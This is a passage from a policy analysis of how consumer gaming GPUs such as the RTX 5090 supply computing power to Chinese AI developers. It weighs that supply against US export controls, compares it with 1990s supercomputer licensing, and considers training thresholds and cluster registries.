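Gaming cards may also have become more important relative to China's own chips than IAPS expected. A million RTX 5090s match the peak arithmetic rate of about 210,000 H100s. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that just under a million H200s would be more than twice China's 2026 output of comparable chips. Domestic output would then be below 500,000, and a year's purchases of gaming cards could equal more than two fifths of it. If the average card were half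 as fast as an RTX 5090, the share would be about a fifth, in line with the forecast. One year is also a poor test of a forecast about totals up to 2035.

IAPS's account of the buyers' motives has proved more accurate. It argued that Chinese firms would have little reason to use gaming cards, except in the short term, if domestic chips became plentiful and their software matured. Domestic production doubled in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, but still fell short of what the largest technology companies wanted. Beijing had already added to the shortage in 2025 by effectively banning purchases of Nvidia's H20, an accelerator designed to comply with US rules. Chinese firms then switched to refurbished and second-hand cards, according to OODA Loop's *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown*.

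### Shortages in late 2026

By September 2026, companies were buying RTX 5090s by the pallet. GamesRadar+'s *The GeForce RTX 5090 isn't a "gaming GPU"* describes photographs of ordinary retail cards bound for AI servers and quotes a post saying that Chinese firms collect the cards from many places and resell them inside AI workstations. The card's list price is $1,999, but by then it cost more than $5,000. Nvidia's 96-gigabyte workstation version, the RTX PRO 6000, cost $16,000.

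Workstation cards are even harder to get in China. Nvidia's new RTX PRO 5500 costs about $11,400, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have together ordered over three million, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Total Chinese orders exceed six million. One of Reuters' sources said Nvidia could make no more than three million worldwide in 2027, and another said buyers might receive only 5–10% of what they ordered. If that applied to all six million, China would get 300,000 to 600,000 cards. The orders may overstate real demand, because buyers who expect rationing have a reason to order more than they need.

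*Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reports that deliveries of the cards should start in the first quarter of 2027 and that the Chinese companies want them mainly for inference. A year earlier, Chinese firms showed little interest in a similar card, the RTX 6000D, because they still hoped that Washington would let them have something better.

Stan also reports that Nvidia will probably give much of its capacity at TSMC to Rubin, its next data-centre platform. Gaming cards and accelerators therefore compete for the same factories. In a shortage, Nvidia decides how much of its capacity goes to each product, and accelerators sell for more. IAPS, however, treats the consumer market as a separate source.

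### Cards with extra memory

Workshops in China get around one of the gaming card's hardware limits by replacing its memory. The best-known result is an RTX 4090 with 48 gigabytes instead of 24. main-horse, in *Testing the 4090 48GB*, describes a hands-on test of a rented server with seven of them:

- The memory was real. Data blocks larger than 24 gigabytes came back intact after a trip to the card and back.
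- Nvidia's standard drivers worked without changes.
- The card reached 170 trillion 16-bit operations a second, slightly above the official 165 trillion for a normal RTX 4090.
- It ran Llama 2 13B in 16 bits, which takes up 27 gigabytes and doesn't fit on a normal card, at 36 tokens a second. The RTX 6000 Ada, an official 48-gigabyte workstation card, managed 33.

The modified driver that restores direct transfers between gaming cards did not work on these cards, so data still has to pass between them through host memory. The extra capacity therefore helps most with jobs that fit on one card. Under Epoch AI's assumptions for 4-bit models, a 48-gigabyte card could hold about 70 billion parameters instead of 28 billion. The test covered one server for only a few days, so it can't show how long the replaced memory lasts.

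Data centres have also used these cards. TechRadar's *Data centers in China are dumping rare 48GB Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs* reports that operators were removing modified versions of the RTX 4090D, a variant for the Chinese market, and reselling them for about $2,700 to $5,500 each. Selling the cards apparently made more money than renting them out for three to five years to recover their cost. This suggests that a large buyer could get second-hand cards when the rental market is weak, though probably in uneven batches.

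### Is commodity hardware still cheap?

IAPS estimated that high-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre GPUs and gave three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar. The RTX 5090's price rose 2.5-fold, from $1,999 to $5,000. If accelerator prices had stayed the same, the advantage in performance per dollar would shrink to between 1.2 and 2.4 times.

The gaming card still seems to have an advantage over renting an H200. After electricity, Luo and colleagues' rate of $0.31 an hour leaves about $11,000 over five years for each card and its share of a server. A $5,000 card would leave $6,000 for its share of the processors, memory and other server parts. Their calculation dates from August 2026 and probably already reflects high prices.

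At $11,000 per card, a million dollars buys about 90 RTX 5090s, which can perform 1.4 × 10²³ operations in ninety days at Puro-2B's speed. Completing a training run the size of Llama 3 70B's in that time would require about $46 million of hardware, compared with about $150 million for GPT-4 and $3.7 billion for Grok 4. These figures exclude networking and buildings, and would be roughly two to four times as high if the cards ran at 15–35% of peak.

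An order for hundreds of thousands of cards would push the price up further. A shop can sell a laboratory a hundred cards without anyone noticing, but 335,000 exceeds the number of RTX PRO 5500s China may receive in 2027 if Nvidia fills only 5% of the orders. Price is therefore a stronger barrier to very large purchases than to small ones, even without export controls.

The RTX 5090, a gaming card, still compares well with its workstation counterpart, the RTX PRO 6000. At $5,000, the RTX 5090 provides 42 billion 16-bit operations per second per dollar, compared with 31 billion for the RTX PRO 6000 at $16,000. Memory costs about the same on both, at $156 per gigabyte on the RTX 5090 and $167 on the RTX PRO 6000. Before the price rise, the RTX 5090's memory cost $62 per gigabyte.

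Host memory is much cheaper than either. Offloading researchers estimate that it costs $3–12 a gigabyte. A server that trains a 72-billion-parameter model with RoundPipe needs 1.4 terabytes, which would cost between $4,300 and $17,000, compared with $40,000 for its eight RTX 5090s. Memory is a larger share of the cost for someone who wants to run DeepSeek-R1 privately. Wang and colleagues' machine has 1.15 terabytes and only two gaming cards, so at $12 a gigabyte its memory would cost more than its GPUs. A further rise in memory prices would affect this kind of machine most, because its design relies on cheap host memory.

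### Borrowing other people's machines

A group that can't afford enough hardware could ask others to contribute theirs. In December 2025, Epoch AI compared the largest volunteer networks with the largest data centres. The biggest active network it found was Templar, which trained Covenant-72B. Epoch AI estimated Templar's effective speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, equal to about 4,700 RTX 5090s at Puro-2B's speed per card. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, a leading data centre, could reach about 3 × 10²⁰ operations a second, about 300 times as fast.

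The real gap may have been wider. Covenant-72B averaged 17 participants, each processing 9,800 tokens a second, which is only about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations a second in total. Epoch AI may have counted machines whose updates the run never used.

Volunteer training runs have grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or 20-fold a year, while the largest conventional runs grew fivefold a year. If both trends continued, volunteer runs would catch up in about five and a half years. To judge whether volunteers could find enough hardware, Epoch AI looked at two older projects that recruited machines on a large scale.

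Folding@home uses volunteers' computers to simulate how proteins move, for medical research. At its peak, it performed 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. A hundred days at that speed would give about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to train GPT-4. About 12,700 RTX 5090s would match that speed today. Training on such a network would be less efficient, though, because the computers would have to exchange gradients, while Folding@home's volunteers ran separate simulations.

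Bitcoin mining shows how much money a decentralised network can attract when participants profit from it. Epoch AI values miners' equipment and buildings at about $30 billion. Mining chips can't train AI models, but Epoch AI estimates that the same sum would pay for a gigawatt-scale data centre and a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. It would also buy 2.7 million RTX 5090 gaming cards at $11,000 each, which could perform about 4 × 10²⁷ operations in ninety days at Puro-2B's speed. That is almost as many cards as the number of RTX PRO 5500s Nvidia can make in a year.

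Epoch AI concludes from these two cases that volunteer networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. The range is wide because growth depends on whether contributors expect to be paid. Hardware is not scarce in principle, since the world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents of AI chips when Epoch AI made its estimate, and some must be idle at any given time. But five companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and they have little reason to lend it. Epoch AI doubts that volunteer networks will match the leading developers' computing power this decade.

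Templar's participants also used data-centre chips, so its size is weak evidence of how many gaming cards a network could recruit. Pluralis' 2025 run, which used more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs, is better evidence, and it was far smaller than Templar's.

### The alternatives for a restricted buyer

A Chinese developer that can't buy the newest Nvidia accelerators has several other options. In the table, we convert quantities into H100-equivalents by comparing peak arithmetic rates. For the RTX PRO 5500, we assume the card is no faster than the more expensive RTX PRO 6000.

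| Source | Quantity | H100-equivalents | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming and workstation cards | Over 1 million in a year | About 210,000 if all were RTX 5090s | Over $5,000 per RTX 5090 |
| RTX PRO 5500 | 300,000–600,000 in 2027 if Nvidia fills 5–10% of orders | At most 150,000–300,000 | $11,400 |
| Chinese accelerators | Fewer than 500,000 comparable to an H200 in 2026 | Under 500,000 | – |
| Licensed H200s | Just under 1 million permitted | Just under 1 million | Purchase price plus a 25% tariff |
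| Smuggled accelerators | – | 290,000–1.6 million through 2025 | $2.8 million for a B300 rack |
| Rented accelerators | – | – | About $4 an hour for an H200 |

Few of the licensed H200s, which look like the largest source on paper, can have arrived by October 2026. Reuters reported that month that Washington was still reviewing exports case by case, and Nvidia's chief executive says the company's share of China's data-centre market has fallen to effectively nothing.

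Domestic accelerators are the most dependable source, since no foreign government can cut off finished chips. IAPS expected them to be about as fast as high-end gaming cards. Even at that speed, they would be the better choice for a large cluster, because their makers design and support them for data centres. But their supply is limited. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses its own Ascend chips, has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States.

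Even by the low end of Epoch AI's estimate, smugglers have brought in more computing power over several years than one year's purchases of gaming cards could provide. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) puts the black-market price of a rack of B300s, which are Blackwell Ultra chips, at $2.8 million. If the rack has 72 chips, like the ones Nvidia sells, each chip costs about $39,000 and provides more arithmetic per dollar than an RTX 5090 at $5,000. If "rack" means a single eight-chip server, each chip costs $350,000, and its arithmetic costs about six times as much as the gaming card's. The second reading fits better with scarcity driving up the price, and it would explain why so many buyers settle for gaming cards.

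Renting abroad is the cheapest way to do a single large training run. Renting enough H200s to do a GPT-4-scale run in ninety days (5,000 to 11,700) would cost $43–100 million at $4 an hour each. At the same share of peak performance, the job would take 24,000 to 55,000 RTX 5090s, which would cost $260–600 million to buy with their servers. Buying them would be worth the price only if the owner kept them busy for years afterwards.

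Rented capacity is also the easiest of these sources to lose, because the provider keeps the chips. In November 2026, Chinese AI firms rushed to reserve Nvidia capacity, concerned that Washington would restrict remote use, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). Downing reports that Nvidia's overseas cloud partners also faced a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers, and that rentals and export-compliant cards were running short at the same time. Gaming cards cost more up front than a rental contract, but a buyer who owns them can't lose access because a provider ends the contract.

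## Export controls and the exemption for consumer chips

The United States has tried before to control computing power with a single measure of speed. In 1992 the government defined a supercomputer as any machine rated above 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) and required a licence to export one. It wanted to keep such machines away from foreign nuclear weapons programmes, code-breakers and designers of advanced conventional weapons. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, trace how the limit rose as ordinary processors got faster. These are the main changes, with the figures from 1996 onwards applying to China and Russia:

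| Announced | Licence required above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| July 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The export limit on computer performance grew almost a thousandfold in ten years. By 2004, most new desktop computers were rated at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), and many of them would have needed a licence for export to China in 1996.

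### What makes a computer controllable

Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, examined whether any limit could still work. They argued that controls make sense only under three conditions:

- Some problems of great importance to national security can't be solved properly without high-performance computers.
- Countries of concern have the expertise to work on those problems.
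- The computers have features that make it possible to control them.

Goodman and colleagues then looked for a range of workable limits. The bottom was the speed of the fastest computer that nobody could effectively control, or of the fastest one that countries of concern could build themselves, whichever was higher. The top was the speed at which important military uses began. In mid-1995 they put the bottom at 4,000–5,000 MTOPS. One group of military uses began at about 7,000 and another at about 10,000, so there was still room for a limit. But they expected the bottom to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade, putting it above the starting points of both groups.

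*Building on the Basics* assesses a computer's controllability by its size, its age, how easily the owner can upgrade it, how many are in use, whether dealers sell it, and the price of its cheapest version. Vendors said that tracking machines became difficult somewhere between about 200 units and several thousand. Price mattered because many university and company departments could buy a system on their own authority if it cost less than about half a million dollars. According to Georgia Tech's page on the study, it formed much of the basis for the policy changes that President Clinton announced in October 1995, which led to the limits of January 1996.

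Clusters were harder to control. Goodman and colleagues noted that a collection of computers is only as controllable as its most controllable part, and most clusters had no controllable part because they used ordinary workstations, standard network equipment and free software. But the links in a cluster were 10 to 100 times worse than those inside an integrated machine, so clusters gave excellent results when each computer could work on a separate problem but did badly on jobs such as weather prediction, where processors constantly exchange data. (Reinforcement-learning rollouts now differ from pre-training in the same way.) The study therefore based its lower bound on integrated machines and gave clusters very little weight.

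That judgement was soon outdated. Goodman and Wolcott's 1998 sequel with Patrick Homer, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, found hardware controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". Two years later, GAO, Congress's audit office, was more critical in *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000). The limit for China and Russia was then 28,000 MTOPS, but people had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. The White House had set the limit slightly above the rating of an eight-processor computer that it expected to be widely available within months, without accounting for clusters. An Indian computing centre on the US government's list of risky buyers was advertising a cluster design.

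Officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that running a cluster was harder than building one. Without a vendor's software, the owner had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move their data by hand. The extra work would have slowed buyers down, though probably not a determined government.

GAO also criticised MTOPS, which depended mostly on a processor's clock rate and left out memory speed and the links between processors. In 1997 a group of officials, academics and industry experts found that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with Adjusted Peak Performance, which still ignored memory.

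### How far the comparison with AI chips goes

The rules on AI chips have the same weakness, because they rate each product separately and buyers can combine many slower ones. An RTX 5090 would also count as hard to control under the 1995 test, since it fits in a shoebox, is sold in shops around the world and costs a hundredth of the $500,000 that once marked the top of the mass market.

Accelerators would not do much better on this test. A small server of them costs well under half a million dollars, and millions of AI chips are now in use, far more than any vendor of the 1990s thought it could track. Smugglers have taken large numbers of accelerators into China, which suggests that the test still works.

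AI developers need far more hardware than the weapons designers of the 1990s did. About twenty of the fastest mass-market processors of August 2000 would have been rated at 70,000 MTOPS, if their ratings are simply added. A given military calculation needed a fixed amount of computing, so the control had failed once a laboratory had one machine that was fast enough. A GPT-4-scale training run takes at least 14,000 RTX 5090s for ninety days, and the largest runs keep growing. A government can therefore lose track of thousands of chips and still slow down a rival that wants to match the leading developers.

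Work that needs only a few cards more closely resembles the problem that 1990s clusters posed for export controls. Fine-tuning an open model to remove its safety training takes about as much hardware as one of those clusters contained, and better software reduces that amount every year.

The computer industry has also changed direction since the 1990s, when supercomputer makers were switching to workstation processors because only workstations and personal computers sold in large enough numbers to pay for developing new chips. Goodman and colleagues warned that controls could fail if manufacturers kept replacing specialised machines with ones built from ordinary components. AI developers now buy enough accelerators to pay for specialised designs, and the gap between those designs and gaming cards is widening. Nvidia also designs both accelerators and gaming cards, whereas many competing companies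 made workstations.

### The present rule and its exemption

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, introduced its first controls on AI chips in October 2022. They applied to chips that exceeded a limit on arithmetic and also had fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, which has slower links than the A100. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced two measures that still apply:

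- total processing performance (TPP) = peak operations per second, in trillions × bits per number
- performance density = TPP / area of the chip in square millimetres

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is the highest value it reaches in any number format, with a multiplication and the addition that follows it counted as two operations. The rules also use performance density because a manufacturer could otherwise stay under a TPP limit by selling the same technology as several smaller chips.

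The treatment of a chip then depends on whether its maker "designed or marketed" it for use in data centres. These are the requirements for exports to China:

| Performance | Data-centre chip | Other chip |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | Licence | Advance notice to BIS |
| TPP of 1,600–4,800 and density of 5.92 or more | Licence | Exempt |
| TPP of 2,400–4,800 and density of 1.6–5.92, or TPP of 1,600–4,800 and density of 3.2–5.92 | Advance notice to BIS | Exempt |

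BIS wanted to avoid controlling more and more ordinary chips as they got faster. It also asked the public how to define chips that raise no concern about large-scale AI training.

Gaming cards with a total processing performance (TPP) above 4,800 can be exported under a licence exception that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes as being for "consumer-grade" chips with AI capabilities. *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* requires the exporter to send BIS the chip's TPP, its performance density and a data sheet showing how the maker markets it at least 25 days before shipping. BIS can then demand a licence application. If it doesn't, the exporter may ship, and may send the same buyer more of the same product up to the quantity and value stated in the notice. The same procedure applies to companies headquartered in China wherever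 they are located, so a subsidiary in Singapore can't legally avoid it.

IAPS therefore describes Chinese buyers' legal access to high-end gaming cards as partial. The notification procedure also suits bulk orders better than retail sales to thousands of gamers, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notification Advance Computing (NAC) process available* allows only one final recipient and one end user per notice.

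The notice gives BIS a record of who is buying the cards it covers and how many. Officials in the 1990s had no such record for computers below the MTOPS limit, and there is none for cards with a TPP below 4,800.

### Three chips against the 4,800 line

This table uses each chip's highest 16-bit arithmetic rate. For the gaming cards, that is the rate with 16-bit totals.

| Chip | Calculation | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Link between chips (GB/s) |
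|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 330 × 16 | 5,280 | 24 | 1.0 | 64 |
| RTX 5090 | 419 × 16 | 6,704 | 32 | 1.8 | 128 |
| H200 | 989.5 × 16 | 15,832 | 141 | 4.8 | 900 |

The RTX 4090 exceeds the performance threshold for export controls by 10%, the RTX 5090 by 40% and the H200 by a factor of 3.3. Exporters need only give advance notice for the gaming cards because Nvidia doesn't market them for data centres.

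TPP overstates the gaming cards' training performance. If it were calculated from their speed with 32-bit accumulation, which is usual in training, the RTX 5090 would score 3,352 and the RTX 4090 2,640, both well below the 4,800 threshold. The H200 has 2.4 times the RTX 5090's TPP, but it does the arithmetic for ordinary 16-bit training 4.7 times as fast.

TPP also leaves out everything in the last three columns, much as MTOPS left out memory and links. A workshop can therefore double an RTX 4090's memory to 48 gigabytes, which makes the card much more useful, without changing its TPP.

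Nvidia's H20 accelerator shows how misleading TPP can be for inference. The Institute for Security and Technology cites an estimate that the H20 is one-sixth as powerful as the H200, which would give it well under half the RTX 5090's TPP. But Nvidia lists the H20's memory bandwidth as 4 terabytes a second, more than twice the RTX 5090's, so it should generate answers for a single user more than twice as fast.

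### Gaming cards made for China

Nvidia also designs gaming cards to stay below the threshold. According to its specifications, the RTX 4090D has 14,592 processing cores, compared with 16,384 in the RTX 4090. If its arithmetic rate is lower in the same proportion, its TPP is about 4,700, so an exporter can send it to China without notifying BIS.

The RTX 5090D is even closer to the limit. Nvidia advertises 2,375 trillion AI operations a second for it and 3,352 trillion for the RTX 5090. These figures assume that half the numbers in a matrix are zeros the chip can skip, but TPP doesn't count the speedup from skipping them. Halving the RTX 5090D's figure gives about 1,188 trillion 4-bit operations a second and a TPP of about 4,750, which is 1% below the limit.

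The reduction lowers the card's rated arithmetic speed by 29%, which should slow training and the reading of long prompts. But the RTX 5090D kept the full 32 gigabytes of memory and 1.8 terabytes a second of bandwidth, so it should write an answer for one user as fast as the unrestricted card. Nvidia later reduced the memory as well, and the second version of the RTX 5090D has 24 gigabytes and about 1.3 terabytes a second of bandwidth.

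Whether these cards need an export licence depends more on whether Nvidia markets them for data centres than on their speed. The RTX 5090D has a performance density of about 6.3, based on the RTX 5090's chip area of 750 square millimetres. If Nvidia marketed the same card for data centres, exporters would need a licence because the limit for data-centre chips is 5.92.

### What changed in 2026

In January 2026 the US government loosened its policy on accelerators. Until then, BIS had generally refused licences to export advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) promises to judge each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter must also meet several conditions:

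- Shipments of the product to China can't exceed half of the number shipped to US customers.
- Exports must not delay US orders or take factory capacity away from US buyers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of the chips before export.
- The buyer must screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote use.
- The exporter must list remote users from China and several other countries.

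The H200 qualifies on both technical measures. Blackwell Ultra fails both, with a TPP of at least 40,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes a second. The bandwidth limit therefore doesn't change whether either chip qualifies. It would matter for a future accelerator that combined modest computing power with very fast memory, as the H20 does. Such a chip could be excellent for inference.

No current gaming card comes near these limits. The RTX 5090 has about a third of the permitted TPP and just over a quarter of the permitted bandwidth. If BIS refused the licence exception for a shipment of gaming cards, the exporter could apply for a licence under the new policy, but its testing and customer checks are designed for sales to data centres.

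Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the new policy reduces the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from a factor of 23.6 to 3.54. That would give Chinese developers much less reason to buy gaming cards. But the smaller gap depends on licences, and few H200s can have reached China by October 2026.

The policy also makes it harder to argue for stricter limits on gaming cards. A government willing to license H200 exports can't easily claim that an RTX 5090 is too powerful to export. It could argue that H200 buyers are checked and gaming card buyers aren't, but that would be a reason to check large buyers of gaming cards rather than ban the cards.

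BIS has been stricter about Chinese companies abroad. In June 2026 it confirmed that exporters still need a licence, or a valid exception, to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* adds that legitimate data-centre operators may keep using chips they already have.

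A further rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Whether this covers an overseas cluster of RTX 5090s depends on how the rule defines an advanced chip. The card's TPP is over 4,800, which puts it in the same control category as the H200. A definition based on that category would include the card, but one based on the data-centre label would not.

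Restricting cloud access to AI chips could increase demand for gaming cards. The Institute for Security and Technology warned in February 2026 that companies might buy hardware instead of renting it if cloud access became harder while less advanced chips remained available. Gaming cards are among the easiest chips for them to buy.

### Keep the distinction, refuse some buyers

IAPS advises BIS to keep the distinction between data-centre and consumer chips for now and eventually replace it with a technical one, though it thinks chip designers could get around every technical definition it knows of. The cards made for China support this view, since Nvidia needed only small changes to bring them under the 4,800 threshold.

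A bandwidth limit would track inference speed better than TPP does, but designers could fit their chips to it just as easily. Adding limits on memory and links would make this harder, but would also subject more ordinary products to export controls.

An export control still partly works when a manufacturer designs a card to fit its limit. The RTX 5090D is slower at arithmetic than the RTX 5090, so a buyer needs about 40% more cards to match the same total rated arithmetic speed. The limit fails mainly for workloads where arithmetic speed isn't the bottleneck.

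Within the existing distinction, IAPS recommends that BIS refuse the licence exception in two cases, one of which is when the buyer is on a US restricted list or closely tied to a listed company through ownership or partnership. The regulation already covers much of this, because exporters can't use the exception for a sale that needs a licence under the separate rules on restricted buyers and military uses. The recommendation would add listed companies' partners and affiliates, who could otherwise buy cards on their behalf.

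The other case is a future gaming card that is highly suitable for large AI workloads. It would be difficult to decide which cards qualify. The RTX 5090 can train small models but is a poor choice for the largest runs. A gaming card with 96 gigabytes of memory, or with NVLink restored, would be a clearer candidate. Judging cards individually would let BIS consider these features without publishing a numerical threshold for designers to work around, but manufacturers would be less certain what they could sell.

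IAPS also wants BIS to monitor where gaming cards go and to make careful customer checks a condition of the exception. It asks manufacturers to withdraw warranties and support from gaming cards in data centres in countries of concern, and to make gaming cards more clearly different from accelerators. Losing the warranty would be a modest deterrent at best, because buyers of rebuilt 48-gigabyte cards have presumably given theirs up already, and the Tsinghua group was willing to modify Nvidia's driver.

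### The burden on ordinary buyers

Almost everyone who buys a gaming card wants it for games or other personal uses, and stricter rules would affect them first. During the consultation on the 2022 controls, one commenter warned that the United States would struggle to keep its lead if it alienated its allies and kept companies from selling consumer technology worldwide. Goodman and colleagues similarly argued in 1995 that trying to control computers below the performance level at which controls can work would burden the industry and damage the credibility of controls in general.

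By their reasoning, the limit should be higher than the rating of the fastest chip that nobody can effectively control, which is arguably the RTX 5090, with a TPP of 6,704. A limit of 4,800 for every kind of chip would therefore be too low. BIS has avoided this problem by treating gaming cards separately, whereas the government kept raising the limit in the 1990s. But the 4,800 limit will apply to more gaming cards with each generation unless BIS raises it or Nvidia keeps making less powerful versions.

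Keeping the exemption also has a drawback, because it benefits any buyer who can pass as an ordinary customer. A laboratory could order a few hundred cards through dealers, which is more than the Tsinghua group used. Closing this route would mean checking small retail purchases around the world, which seems out of proportion to what it would prevent.

### Enforcement

The United States had trouble enforcing its export limits in the 1990s, when they covered far fewer machines. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe how Russia got around licence requirements and installed 16 IBM computers at a nuclear weapons laboratory. After two years of negotiations, Russia agreed to move them to a commercial computing centre. In 1997 a distributor in Hong Kong allegedly sold a Sun computer without a licence to a research institute run by the Chinese military. China did not allow US officials to check how buyers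 used exported computers until 1998, and in January 2002 the backlog of these inspections was about 700.

Chinese companies bought more than a million gaming and workstation cards in one recent year, so inspectors could check only a tiny fraction of them. The Institute for Security and Technology doubts that US officials can verify how buyers in China use even licensed H200s, because companies can redirect chips after import or hide their owners behind shell companies. IAPS describes BIS as understaffed and reliant on outdated tools, and supported the agency's request to raise its budget from $191 million to $223 million for 2025.

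Enforcement is more realistic against manufacturers and distributors, because a handful of US companies dominate the market for gaming cards and their large distributors are far easier to check than individual buyers. A laboratory that wanted 14,000 RTX 5090s would have to place conspicuous orders or spread its purchases over many dealers and countries. Goodman and colleagues considered controls useful as long as they made buyers spend substantially more money, time and effort. Better checks on distributors might achieve that for 14,000 cards, but they would probably make little difference for a purchase as small as the 96 cards at Tsinghua.

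## Training thresholds, chip registries and on-chip limits

Export controls apply when a chip changes hands. Governments can also set rules for large training runs, make owners register their clusters, or have manufacturers build limits into chips. Gaming cards weaken some of these measures much more than others.

### Training thresholds

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Both thresholds cover operations on any type of chip, so switching from H200s to gaming cards doesn't exempt a training run.

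Training on gaming cards might even bring a run under regulation sooner. Large models usually need activation recomputation on these cards, which adds a third to the arithmetic. A run that would otherwise take 8 × 10²⁴ operations then takes 1.07 × 10²⁵, which puts it above a 10²⁵ threshold. Regulators would have to decide whether the repeated operations count, and Ansari cites a warning by Casper and colleagues that ambiguities in this kind of accounting create loopholes.

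Gaming cards make large runs harder to detect. Regulators in the EU, the US and the UK have relied on self-reported figures from developers, and Ansari finds that none of the three has an independent technical way to verify them. The best existing evidence comes from cloud companies, which already record chip types, hours of use, power and network traffic for billing. Researchers have used such data to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested the method on customers who try to disguise their work.

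Nvidia's licence terms keep most gaming cards out of the rental market, so regulators can learn little about them from cloud records.

Electricity meters cover privately owned machines. At Puro-2B's speed, about 6,700 RTX 5090s would reach the EU threshold in ninety days, and the cards alone would draw 3.9 megawatts. An electricity company would notice a customer of that size, but it couldn't tell from power use alone whether the customer was training AI, simulating the climate or running financial models. Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring would raise false alarms.

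Training thresholds can miss capable models whatever hardware they were trained on, which is a bigger problem than gaming cards. According to McCandlish, most Claude models of 2026 fall below California's threshold. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in pre-training, and letting a finished model reason for longer can improve its answers without further training. Lower thresholds would cover more models, but they would also burden many harmless academic and business projects.

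### Registering clusters

A registry applies to hardware before anyone trains a model on it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the strictest detailed proposal. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI an extinction risk. The draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to place any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility that inspectors can visit.

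That is a very low limit. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required cloud companies to report clusters above 10²⁰ operations a second, a threshold about 6,300 times as high.

The draft treaty defines AI chips broadly enough to include hardware that owners can "effectively" repurpose for AI, so gaming cards could count. It adds up either the chips' total processing performance (TPP) or their memory, and a cluster needs to exceed only one of the two limits. This table shows how many gaming cards it would take, with ordinary training arithmetic added for comparison:

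| What the registry counts | Limit | RTX 5090s | RTX 4090s | RTX 4090s rebuilt with 48 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 253,184 | 38 | 48 | 48 |
| GPU memory | 1,280 GB | 41 | 54 | 27 |
| 16-bit arithmetic with 32-bit totals | 15,824 TFLOP/s | 76 | 96 | 96 |

The 24 cards that began training Puro-2B amount to about 10 H100-equivalents by TPP, and the 96 used later amount to about 41. The Tsinghua group would therefore have had to register only for the second phase, but it would have needed approval for the training run either way because the run took 1.7 × 10²² operations. Luo and colleagues also trained a version for about $4,400 that scored higher than Qwen2-1.5B. By the usual rule, that version took 1.1 × 10²² operations, just above the treaty's lower threshold.

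Counting by TPP restricts gaming cards more tightly because it overstates their training speed. An owner could keep at most 37 RTX 5090s unregistered. At the speed of Puro-2B's first phase, those cards would take about 13 days to perform 10²² operations and three and a half years to perform 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week for the smaller total and two years for the larger. Counting by speed in ordinary training arithmetic would treat the two kinds of chip more equally, but it would let an owner keep twice as many RTX 5090s unregistered unless the memory limit also applied.

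The memory limit is useful because it covers the extra memory on rebuilt cards, which TPP does not measure. But it does not cover host memory, which offloading uses in place of GPU memory. Wang and colleagues' machine for DeepSeek-R1 has only two RTX 5090s, so it comes to 0.85 H100-equivalents. A server with eight RTX 4090s comes to 2.7 and can fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter model in an afternoon.

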